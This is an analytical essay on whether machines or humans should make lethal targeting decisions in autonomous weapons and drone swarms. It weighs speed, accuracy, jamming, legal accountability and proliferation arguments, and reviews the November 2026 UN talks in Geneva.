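Commanders can also organise the airspace around a Patriot battery by assigning aircraft routes, heights and codes, and by setting up the safe return corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended. A Patriot battery shot down the Tornado despite such measures. An army can't organise a town in the same way, because residents don't carry transponders and can't be expected to follow published routes.

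Air defence also normally aims at machines. An incoming missile has no crew, and firing at a false track often wastes only an interceptor. The F/A-18 shootdown was an exception. A swarm sent to attack combatants in a town would usually target people, so a false identification would be much more likely to kill someone.

A swarm can also be under less time pressure than a Patriot crew. If the crew hesitates, its members or the people they protect may die. A robot that finds a possible fighter can sometimes back away or look again, and if it waits too long, the army may lose only the robot. But waiting may also get people killed if the fighter is about to shoot at nearby soldiers or residents.

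Patriot's nine intercepts are therefore weak evidence that a swarm could choose its targets well in a town. The failures are more relevant, because they arose from conditions that a swarm commander could easily face, including broken radio links, an icon on a screen that can't be checked against anything else, and long experience of the software being right. Fixing the transponders or narrowing the missile criteria would not remove those conditions in a town.

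## The argument for letting machines decide

In 2021 General John Murray asked a conference on the law of war to imagine a hundred drones flying at American troops. Murray led Army Futures Command, which plans the US Army's future weapons. He wondered whether a person could pick out the right drones and "make 100 individual engagement decisions", and whether a human in the loop was necessary when the target was a machine. Asia Times reports that he described the swarm as three kilometres away and said nobody would have 30 seconds to stand around a map and discuss it.

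Murray was talking about shooting down drones, though the question sounds like a proposal to let machines kill people when it is quoted out of context. According to Breaking Defense, he wanted a person to take part in decisions that would have "a lethal effect against another human".

### How far the officials would go

Two Air Force officials were also cautious that year. Michael Kanaan, who ran operations at the service's AI partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected AI to do more of the finding and distinguishing of targets while people made the high-level decisions. Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, then a deputy chief of staff, said the debate over removing people from the loop of a lethal weapon "has not been settled yet".

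The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory group that Congress created, made a fuller case in its final report of March 2021. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it agrees that human judgment must be involved in decisions to take human life, but argues that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or a group of targets, machines can carry out the remaining steps and the person is still accountable. NSCAI calls a rule that someone must authorise every step "neither realistic nor desirable", and warns that it could push commanders towards unguided weapons that do more damage to bystanders. The commission's 15 members included executives from Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, according to Times Free Press' *AI panel urges US to boost tech skills*, so some of them worked for companies that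 might sell the technology.

AP reported in June 2026 that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit. But in a May speech, reported in Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026), he said there would "always be a human in the loop" when troops use violence. *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’* (White and Schogol, 2026) quotes his comparison with the first person to use a sling, who had to be confident that the stone would hit what he aimed at. The remarks are compatible if software proposes the targets and a person with good reason to trust the software approves them.

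So these officials don't all want machines to decide, and most of them stop well short of letting machines choose which people to kill. Their remarks still supply the premises of a stronger argument:

1. Some fights move too fast for people to decide on each target.
2. Machines will be accurate enough at identifying targets.
3. Waiting for a person costs lives.
4. Opponents will let their machines decide anyway.

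If all four are true, a commander who insists on approving every engagement loses soldiers, and perhaps the battle, without preventing many mistakes. But all four can be true when a ship is under missile attack, while most can be false during a search through a town.

### A hundred targets at ten seconds each

If one operator needed ten seconds to examine each of Murray's hundred drones and approve its destruction, doing this for all of them would take nearly 17 minutes.

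| Arrangement | Human decisions | Time needed | What a person knows about each drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator approves each drone | 100 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | What ten seconds at a screen can show |
| Ten operators approve ten drones each | 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | The same |
| One operator approves a defined group | 1 | 10 seconds, or more for a careful look | That it belongs to the group |
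| Full delegation | None during the attack | None | Only what the commander expected beforehand |

Drones flying at 100 kilometres per hour would cover Murray's three kilometres in 108 seconds. One operator could check ten drones in that time. Ten operators could just finish checking the whole swarm if no two checked the same drone and the guns fired without delay. At 200 kilometres per hour, the drones would arrive in 54 seconds, and the defenders would need twenty operators on duty day and night. Adding operators therefore helps against a slow attack but soon becomes impractical as the drones get faster.

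A person could give a single approval for the whole group in either attack. Paul Scharre, who advised DARPA on URSA, made this point in 2021 when he asked whether a person who decides to engage a swarm must "individually select each target". For incoming drones, the answer is surely no. If no friendly aircraft are in the area and a hundred drones are heading for a base, the facts that justify shooting down the first also justify shooting down the rest, and examining each one would be unlikely to change the decision.

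The same reasoning fails for a hundred people in a town, because some may be valid targets and others not. Group approval works when one observation can establish that every member of the group is a valid target, which depends much more on what the targets are than on how many there are. The commission recognises part of this when it says that a weapon operating for a long time in a city may need more frequent human authorisation than one operating for as long underwater or in space.

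Some people who want tighter control also think that counting approvals is the wrong way to measure it. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for meaningful human control but wants the Pentagon to judge AI by how far people keep control of the process, rather than by whether a person is in or on the loop.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), instead recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before a lethal autonomous engagement. It warns that with less time an operator can end up approving engagements without judging them. Five seconds for each of the hundred drones would add up to more than eight minutes, but the proposal exempts time-critical defences. The exemption doesn't resolve the other objection to a fixed minimum, that five seconds may be far too short in a town.

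### Which delay to cut

The first premise is about how long a person takes to decide, but officials often mean something else by speed. General Caine said in September 2026 that the advantage will go to the side that sees, understands, decides and acts first, according to MeriTalk's *Caine Urges Joint Force to Adapt Now for Contested, Technology-Driven War*. An army can speed up three of those four steps and still leave the decision to a person. Hegseth said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command that month, but the command was supposed to build and supply equipment faster.

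At Project Convergence, an Army exercise in autumn 2020, software found possible targets in satellite images and passed them to the artillery in tens of seconds instead of the usual tens of minutes. Murray stressed that a person approved each computer-generated order before it went to the guns. The exercise suggests that an army can get nearly all of this improvement in speed without removing the human decision.

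But this kind of success creates pressure to shorten the human decision too. Suppose finding and passing on a target takes 20 minutes and approving it takes ten seconds, less than 1 percent of the total. If software cuts the 20 minutes to 20 seconds, the same approval takes up a third of the time, and someone looking to save more time will notice it, even though the person is no slower than before and the ten seconds may not matter to the battle.

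### What the dogfights tested

DARPA has tested machine speed most directly in close-range air combat. It held the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare for the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the aim in *AlphaDogfight Trials* as exploring whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), eight teams had less than a year to develop agents that flew simulated F-16s. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory hosted three rounds. The agents fought each other in the last round, and the winner then fought a human pilot.

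At the first trial, in late 2019, the agents struggled just to fly. The eventual winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, improved through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts based on the results. Heron said its agent had learned from at least 4 billion training examples, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the agent shot down 213 opponents and lost 16 times in simulated fights against other programs.

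On 20 August 2020 the agent fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger and won all five rounds. Banger had seen the earlier fights and tried to evade the agent's attacks, but he never fired a shot. The agent was far better at this task, and few people would now expect a human to win in the same simulator.

But the simulator also helped the machine a good deal. C4ISRNET's *AI algorithm defeats human fighter pilot in simulated dogfight* (2020) reports that the agent had perfect information, which pilots never have in real combat. A real aircraft would have to work out its opponent's position from sensors. Banger flew with a joystick and a virtual reality headset, so he couldn't feel the aircraft turn. GTRI, the research institute behind one of the losing agents, points out that fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality.

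The agent also won by flying at its opponent and taking gunshots from high angles, which Justin Mock, a fighter pilot and DARPA's commentator, said pilots would never do in training. Mock said the agent often made the basic mistake of turning away to where it predicted the other aircraft would go, but its aim made up for this. The agent may therefore have won partly because it risked collisions in a simulator, where nobody could die. An uncrewed fighter might take the same risk in a real war, so it could keep this advantage.

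ACE then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes a multimillion-dollar modification of the aircraft and a digital environment for testing new AI behaviour. In September 2023 software flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The safety pilots in the X-62A didn't have to take over during the dogfights. The flights are good evidence that such software can control a real fighter near another aircraft, which the simulation couldn't establish. DARPA and the Air Force didn't announce who won, so the flights aren't evidence that the software would beat a good pilot in the air.

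The only other aircraft in the simulated fights was the enemy, so the agent did not have to decide whether it was an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The trials therefore support the first premise for flying and aiming, the parts of an engagement that come after someone has selected the target. DARPA drew much the same conclusion. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed ACE, wanted software to handle the dogfight while the pilot on board supervised several aircraft and concentrated on strategy.

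### Flash cards and 98.8 percent

Murray supported the second premise with a comparison from his career. The Army used to test tank gunners with flash cards of friendly and enemy vehicles, and it considered a 19-year-old who got 80 percent right ready for battle. He said experimental algorithms could reach about 98.8 percent.

The comparison is less favourable to machines than it looks. Eighty percent was the pass mark, so many gunners presumably did better. Murray didn't say whether the algorithms took the same test, and a tank is easier to identify than a fighter in civilian clothes. Even a system that is 98 percent accurate can be wrong about half the people it flags, as in the earlier example of a district with 20 fighters.

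A hundred drones with the same software can also all make the same mistake on the same morning, for example because the enemy has repainted its trucks, whereas ten gunners who each make a few mistakes will probably confuse different vehicles. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned at a congressional hearing that small changes in the input to statistical AI can produce substantially different outputs, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). An average error rate from a test range is a poor guide to how often this will happen.

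Developers seem to be aware of the difficulty. KJZZ reported that in the October 2026 audit of ten Pentagon AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Anthropic told the Pentagon that today's leading systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". By Chung's account, even OFFSET was based on the assumption that algorithms would become reliable enough at identifying enemies. Its experiments used printed tags, so they couldn't test that assumption.

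People who favour delegation rightly reply that human soldiers make terrible mistakes too. The crew of the Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. The commission says misidentification is the leading cause of accidental engagements in combat and that accurate software could reduce it. Testers can also try a program on a million pictures before it is used in combat, which they can't do with a soldier. If a machine made fewer errors than people do under realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to fool it, the second premise would be true for that machine in those conditions. Murray's figure doesn't establish this, and he was describing software that made a recommendation to a gunner, who still pulled the trigger.

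### When waiting costs lives

The third premise is clearly true of some defences. The Army's C-RAM gun shoots down rockets and mortar shells after a radar detects them, and an operator who examined each shell would usually be too late. According to Asia Times, officials credit the gun with more than 375 successful intercepts, with no friendly-fire losses or collateral damage. C-RAM also stops firing when it senses a conflict in its radar picture and resumes when the conflict clears, so a fast weapon can include a pause.

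Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, uses similar cases. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he asks who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones by itself to protect a base full of sleeping soldiers. Probably very few people would, as long as somebody keeps friendly aircraft out of the beam's path.

Delay saves lives as well. The British Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited. A simple formula helps to compare the two effects. Let *e* be the share of the machine's choices that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a person would catch, and *d* the chance that waiting for the person costs a life. If every uncaught error also costs one life, and the person never blocks a correct engagement, delegation loses fewer lives when

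*d* > *e* × *c*

If *e* is 1.2 percent, based on Murray's accuracy figure, and people catch half the errors, approval saves six lives in every 1,000 engagements. The commander should delegate if waiting leads to 20 deaths in those 1,000 engagements, but keep the approval if it leads to two.

When uncrewed drones attack a base, a wrong choice rarely kills anyone, so human approval saves almost no lives and even a small risk from waiting is enough to justify letting the machine decide. In a town, where errors are likely to kill more people and a robot can often wait safely, the case for human approval is usually stronger. The formula counts a soldier's death and a bystander's equally and ignores everything except the number of deaths, so it can't settle whether delegation is right. But it does explain why people who start from the same premise reach opposite conclusions when they have different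 weapons in mind.

If the operator accepts every recommendation, *c* is zero and the approval only causes delay. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, said at the same hearing as Chapa that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Someone who favours delegation could agree with her and propose removing the button. Where combat allows, an army could instead give the operator more time, better information and fewer targets, which would make the approval worth keeping.

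### What opponents are doing

Murray said Russia and China aren't having this kind of ethical debate. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, a former deputy commander of Army Futures Command, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are aiming to replace humans with AI. The commission found "little evidence" that American competitors have equally rigorous procedures for autonomous weapons, and said that Russia's and China's processes, if they exist, are secret.

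Secrecy is weak evidence of what an army lets its machines do. The commission also cites a Chinese manufacturer that advertises that its Blowfish A3 drone can carry out lethal strikes autonomously, but advertisements tend to exaggerate. Even if an opponent does let its weapons decide when to fire, they may work badly. The commission itself says Russia sent poorly performing ground robots to Syria. Drones that attack the wrong targets are wasted, so copying an enemy that uses them would be a mistake.

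The reply is that a defender can't choose the speed of an attack. If missiles arrive in 90 seconds, it makes no difference whether a person or a program launched them. This is correct, but it means the fourth premise adds little to the first. A fast attack justifies a fast defence whatever the enemy's policy is, but it doesn't follow that one's own machines should choose people to attack in the enemy's towns.

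Michael told the podcast that he had put scenarios to Anthropic during contract talks, beginning with a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond. By his account, the company offered one exception for the missile and another for a drone swarm, and he objected that he couldn't predict every use for the next 20 years. The Pentagon then insisted on permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic disputes parts of his version. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael told senators the rules on autonomy need updating because of what adversaries could do and what the Pentagon learned in Iran.

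He is right that nobody can list every future emergency, but the 2023 directive doesn't require such a list. It exempts certain defensive weapons from the senior review, lets officials approve others and allows a waiver for urgent need. Unpredictable threats are a good argument for a review that can finish in days, but not for general permission, which would also cover weapons for which there was plenty of time to seek approval.

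### Machines that return each other's fire

Speed can also make a war more likely or harder to stop. The commission warns that weapons on opposing sides may interact in complicated ways that nobody has tested, and that automation will leave less time to calm a crisis.

Suppose two countries patrol the same strait with armed drone boats, and both program them to fire back within two seconds. A boat on one side mistakes a flare for a shot and fires. The other side's boat returns fire, and its neighbours join in. There could be ten rounds of shooting within 20 seconds. An officer who needs a minute to understand what is happening would still be reading the first alert. Every boat after the first follows a rule that sounds defensive. A human crew could also make the first mistake, as the F-16 pilot did when he attacked a Patriot battery in 2003, but slower exchanges give both sides more chances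 to stop.

Michael considers an autonomous attack on a hypersonic missile low-risk because it would happen in space and the interceptor would only hit something heading for Americans. The Pentagon hopes to hit such a missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys. The interceptor would then have to act while the other country's intentions might still be unclear. If it destroyed a test rocket by mistake, that might start a war even if nobody was killed.

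Supporters of delegation can answer that machines don't panic. A drone boat has no crew to protect, so its owner can program it to absorb the first shot, limit its response or withdraw. That could make it safer than a boat with a frightened crew. But each side would have to trust the other to do the same. The commission opposes a ban on autonomous weapons partly because nobody can verify what software a weapon contains, and for the same reason neither side could verify the other's promise that its drones will hold fire. A navy that expects the other side's boats to shoot at once has a reason to make its own respond faster.

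The commission therefore recommends talks with Russia and China, international standards for testing, and a clear public statement that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Although it rejects a general requirement for human approval, and a nuclear attack might leave very little time to respond, in this case it puts the danger of a mistake above the danger of delay. INSS's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, from a research institute at the US National Defense University, also expects forces that act at computer speed to have an advantage, but says that a human in the loop helps to control escalation. That person would need enough independent information to doubt the machine. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Horowitz, the real risks come less from killer drones than from generals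 who trust their dashboards too much.

### When the link fails

Lost contact is a separate reason to delegate, though people often confuse it with speed. A Mind Matters article (2023) that draws on the book *The Case for Killer Robots* lists three situations in which human oversight may be unwise: when events move too fast for people, when autonomy gives an overwhelming advantage, and when communication with the weapon is unwise or impossible. An operator with a jammed radio can't approve anything, however slow the battle is, and adding more operators doesn't help.

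The war in Ukraine has made this problem urgent. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties, so both sides have strong reasons to jam them. Caine said in September that some drones there use computer vision to keep flying towards their targets when satellite navigation or the radio link fails. Faster decisions by the pilot would not have solved this problem, because the drone has to keep working when the pilot cannot reach it.

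Just Security discusses three examples that come up often. They differ in what the drone decides after losing contact and in how much people outside the armies involved can know about that decision.

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone that government forces used in Libya's civil war. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of autonomous weapons there, including attacks in which the Kargu-2 struck supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator fully carries out its precision strikes. The missing connection doesn't settle the matter, because an operator may have picked a truck before the link ended or the drone may have found it by itself, and the damage would look the same.

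Russia's V2U is closer to a weapon that chooses its own targets, if the reports are accurate. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia deployed it in February 2025 and calls it an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and then dives into a target. It can reportedly operate where jamming blocks radio control and use AI to find, select and attack targets. Ukraine can examine Russian drones that crash on its territory, but it is at war with Russia and may benefit from making them sound alarming. Even a captured drone might show only what its software can do, and its settings on a particular mission could have been more restrictive.

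The human role is more clearly documented for Ukraine's own drones. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. If a drone lost its signal, it could adjust its course, use its camera to identify and prioritise targets, and explode on impact. This is terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight. A homing missile works in a similar way, but a drone that ranks the aircraft on an airfield also makes a small choice of its own. White and Schogol mention a rumour that drones in Ukraine now track human faces, but this is poor evidence that anyone has let machines choose which people to attack.

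Terminal guidance solves much of the jamming problem while leaving target selection to a person. Some armies also control drones through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. A commander needs to let the drone choose a target only when it loses contact before anyone has found one.

Jamming is common enough to make delegation tempting. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts off 40 of them before their operators have chosen targets. If those 40 must turn back or crash, the army loses two-fifths of its attack. If they are allowed to search for targets themselves, some will probably hit enemy vehicles that would otherwise have escaped. For an army short of shells and soldiers, this may be a stronger reason to delegate than slow human reactions, and it applies to attack as well as defence. The drawback is that nobody can call the drones back. Little can change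 in the last five seconds before a drone hits a tank its operator chose, but a drone that searches a road for an hour may meet an ambulance, a surrendering crew or its own side's troops, and its operator won't know.

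## The argument for requiring a human decision

People object to letting machines choose targets for four reasons. The law of war requires judgments that software may be unable to make, and someone has to be answerable for each killing. Many people think a machine should never decide to kill someone, however accurate it is. Others worry mainly that cheap autonomous weapons would reach terrorists. Better software could ease the legal concern while worsening the one about terrorists, so a rule that addresses one concern may do little for another.

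### Judgments that the law requires

As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, an attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. Lawyers call these duties distinction, proportionality and precaution. Distinction is the identification problem that URSA worked on. Proportionality is probably harder to automate, because it requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the attack's military advantage, and the two have no common unit.

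If a sniper is on the roof of an apartment building with six residents inside, software might count the residents and estimate what a warhead would do to them. But the value of killing the sniper depends on the rest of the battle. It is high if he is pinning down soldiers who are trying to evacuate their wounded, and close to nothing if those soldiers are about to leave by another road. The drone's camera shows the same man in both cases. Precaution raises similar questions, such as whether the soldiers could wait ten minutes or use a smaller weapon.

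The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, stresses that the effects of these weapons are difficult to predict and limit. An operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where, which makes it hard to judge in advance how many bystanders an attack might harm.

However, the law binds people rather than machines, and a commander can make many of these judgments before launching the weapon. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that experienced operators who know the law can use autonomous weapons lawfully if the design includes suitable controls. He thinks a ban would be counterproductive because the weapons could make the use of force more ethical. His case is convincing for weapons used over open sea, but in a town the commander's assessment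 may be out of date within minutes, while the weapon is still searching.

Heller (2023), a legal scholar, objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. The crew of the Vincennes did neither, which is a good reason not to assume that a human decision is lawful. But anyone who wants to replace soldiers with machines still has to show that the machines do better in the same conditions, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for decisions about people in towns.

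### Answering for a machine's mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of what an autonomous weapon does. Suppose a swarm passes all its tests and then attacks a wedding because guests are firing rifles into the air. Its programmers didn't choose the target and had warned that errors were possible. The commander followed the instructions, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. Anews reports that the UN human rights office also raised concerns about accountability before the November 2026 talks on these weapons.

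Armies usually answer that the commander is responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for where the shells land, and the Pentagon's directive already imposes duties on whoever authorises an autonomous weapon. The think tank CNAS, whose Paul Scharre advised DARPA on URSA, proposed seven principles for using autonomy while preserving human judgment and responsibility (CNAS, 2021).

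Blaming the commander is fair when the commander should have foreseen the mistake, as when weddings with gunfire are common in the region and the commander never asked how the software would treat them. The legal doctrine of command responsibility is harder to apply, because it covers crimes by subordinates that a commander failed to prevent or punish, and a machine can't commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander over the decision to launch.

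That leaves failures that no careful tester or commander would have expected. A soldier who murders a prisoner against orders is to blame, but if a machine does something equally unexpected, perhaps nobody is. Armies already face a similar problem when a bomb with a defective fin kills people without anyone having done wrong, and the state can compensate the families. Such cases may be tolerable if they are rare. But the less anyone can explain a weapon's choices, the easier it becomes to call every error unforeseeable, and a commander who would be blamed for known flaws has a reason not to look for them.

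Requiring human approval doesn't always ensure that someone can fairly be held responsible either. By Hawley's account, the director whose order led a Patriot battery to shoot down an F/A-18 in 2003 may not have known that the order would launch a missile. An investigation can identify a person who gave an order without knowing that, but it would be unfair to blame that person for a decision to fire.

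### Whether a machine may decide to kill a person

Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, if a person is to be killed, they are owed a decision by someone who understands what killing a human being means and could choose not to do it. The objection applies even when the machine picks the right fighter, so lower error rates don't answer it.

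*Crimes of Dispassion* makes a related argument about whole armies. Colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide involved systematic violence, and AI could make killing faster and even more systematic. A massacre by soldiers needs many people to go along with it, and some may refuse or report it. A swarm will refuse only if its designers built it to, so a government that controls the software needs fewer willing people.

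Those who would accept a machine's decision can appeal to the interests of the people at risk. If clearing a district would kill 30 residents by mistake with humans deciding and 10 with a machine deciding, most residents would probably choose the machine. Heller also disputes that a decision to kill requires a combatant who can suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. Artillery crews usually don't see the people they kill, so a strict demand for individual consideration would condemn much of modern warfare, not just autonomous weapons.

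The numbers in this example are invented, though. If a machine's decisions killed as many residents as a soldier's, the residents would have no reason to give up the chance that a person might hesitate. The dignity argument also applies only to weapons that target people, so it gives little reason to require a human decision for a laser that shoots down drones.

### Terrorists with the same drones

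Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which opposes autonomous weapons, said in 2021 that lethal autonomous weapons "cheap enough that every terrorist can afford them" were not in America's interest. He said the world should stigmatise and ban them like biological weapons. The UN human rights office warned in 2026 that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals could find it increasingly easy to get autonomous weapons that target people, according to Anews.

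Terrorists can already fly explosive drones by remote control. Autonomy would let one person launch fifty, keep them working where police jam radio signals, and leave before the attack begins.

A rule that soldiers must approve every target would do almost nothing to slow the spread of weapons that can attack on their own. An army could obey the rule while using drones whose software can also attack without approval, and anyone who stole the drones or copied the software could switch the approval step off. To slow the spread, governments would have to restrict what companies build and sell as well as how armies use it.

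Such a restriction would be hard to enforce. Terrorists wouldn't sign the treaty, and the only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be software. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence opposed a ban partly for that second reason, and Tegmark called its position a strategic mistake. The comparison with biological weapons is also imperfect, because armies have found little use for those weapons but badly want drones that can resist jamming.

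A ban could still help even if some workshops kept building the weapons. A group that assembles twenty drones from hobby parts is less dangerous than one that can buy thousands left over from a war, and mass production for armies would make the weapons cheap. But the ban would only work if the countries with the largest arms industries joined.

### A Ranger platoon in Khowst

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, as he recounts in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). The platoon was twenty hours into a firefight and had already taken casualties. It had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke was drifting up the ridge from a burning ammunition cache. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers using high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team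 confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

A human controlled this engagement by any ordinary standard. Ramos had air support, radios, highly trained soldiers and three sources that agreed. But their agreement may have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because people who have just heard that the enemy is close tend to see enemies when something moves. The Patriot operators in 2003 also grew more confident when a second battery reported a missile.

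A machine that fired whenever three sources agreed would have made the same mistake. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. If such a program had been given the locations of all three Ranger platoons, it could have warned him that the target was too close to one of them. So the incident supports letting software warn against an attack, but not letting it start one.

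Ramos's judgment did not prevent the error, but he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Sparrow fears that no one would be responsible in this way after a machine's mistake. The account therefore supports the responsibility argument more than it supports the claim that people choose targets more accurately.

Ramos nevertheless makes the accuracy claim too. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but says that AI "structurally cannot replace" people in close combat on the ground. He argues that soldiers there infer intent from context and behaviour, while software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He may be right about current systems, but it is a much stronger claim that no future system could do it. His own example doesn't support that claim, because the Rangers misinterpreted movement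 in a confusing place. However, one mistake in a 27-hour fight is little evidence of how often soldiers judge correctly.

### Four limits on a swarm attack

Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, they hold that no offensive autonomous weapon should be used without it. The phrase has no agreed definition, but people who use it generally mean that someone knows enough about the target and its surroundings, has time to decide, and can stop the attack. This is stricter than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander may be able to exercise entirely before launch. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* raises the alternative of meaningful human certification, which could establish how a weapon performs in tests but not who is in a particular street on the day of the attack.

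More specific limits are easier to compare. In a hypothetical attack, a commander sends 40 armed drones into four city blocks where the enemy has ten trucks with mounted guns and 30 fighters on foot. Some residents have stayed.

| Proposed limit | Gun trucks | Fighters on foot | A drone that loses contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every target | A person approves each one | A person approves each one | May finish an approved attack |
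| Approval of a bounded area and time | The swarm chooses | The swarm chooses | May keep choosing until the time runs out |
| Ban on autonomously targeting people | The swarm chooses | A person selects them | May still attack trucks |
| Ban on all autonomous weapons | A person selects them | A person selects them | May finish an attack on a selected target |

Approving all 40 targets at ten seconds each would take six minutes and 40 seconds. That delay may be acceptable in an attack the commander chose to start, though some of the trucks will probably have moved. Requiring approval protects the residents only if the approver can see more than an icon for each target.

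How well limits on area and time protect people depends on how tight the limits are. A commander who permits attacks on anything hostile in one courtyard for the next two minutes is close to deciding about particular people, provided someone has just looked into the courtyard. If the permission covers all four blocks for an hour, the swarm must decide about residents the commander has never seen.

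A ban on targeting people would keep some of the military benefit, because a drone could still find a truck after losing its radio link. But the truck's crew would probably die, and the software might mistake a resident's pickup for a gun truck. The treaty would also have to define when a weapon aimed at a vehicle is really targeting the driver.

In this attack, a ban on all autonomous weapons would work much like requiring a person to approve every target, except that the operator might be able to select a defined group of trucks together. The two policies differ more in other cases. A complete ban would also outlaw the Harpy and, unless the treaty made an exception, Patriot's automatic mode, so it gives too little weight to the speed argument. Concerns about law and dignity are weakest when a weapon shoots at incoming missiles. A ban that broad therefore needs support from the argument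 about terrorists, but terrorists have little use for missile defences.

The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Since 2021 it has suggested limiting the types of target and how long, where and in what situations the weapons are used, for example only where there are no civilians. That last limit would stop the swarm from choosing even the trucks, because residents are still in the four blocks. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to regulate others. Neither proposal would ban everything the Pentagon calls an autonomous weapon.

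### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states, and any one of them can block a decision. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules but not on whether the rules would be binding.

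Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. In a UN General Assembly committee the previous month, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations, but that committee doesn't need consensus.

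The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wants new law, who was disappointed but thought the result "could have been much worse".

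The United States and Russia both oppose binding rules, but Russia did more to hold up the talks. InfoCom reports that some formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian objections to procedure. The US position fits its directive, which lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). It took this position even though its army has strong reasons to want drones that resist jamming.

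China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 working paper for the convention, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with features such as indiscriminate killing and no way to stop them once started. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so the prohibition would probably leave most of the swarms in this debate legal. Khaama Press and InfoCom don't list China among the countries that opposed binding rules in November, but this doesn't mean China supported them.

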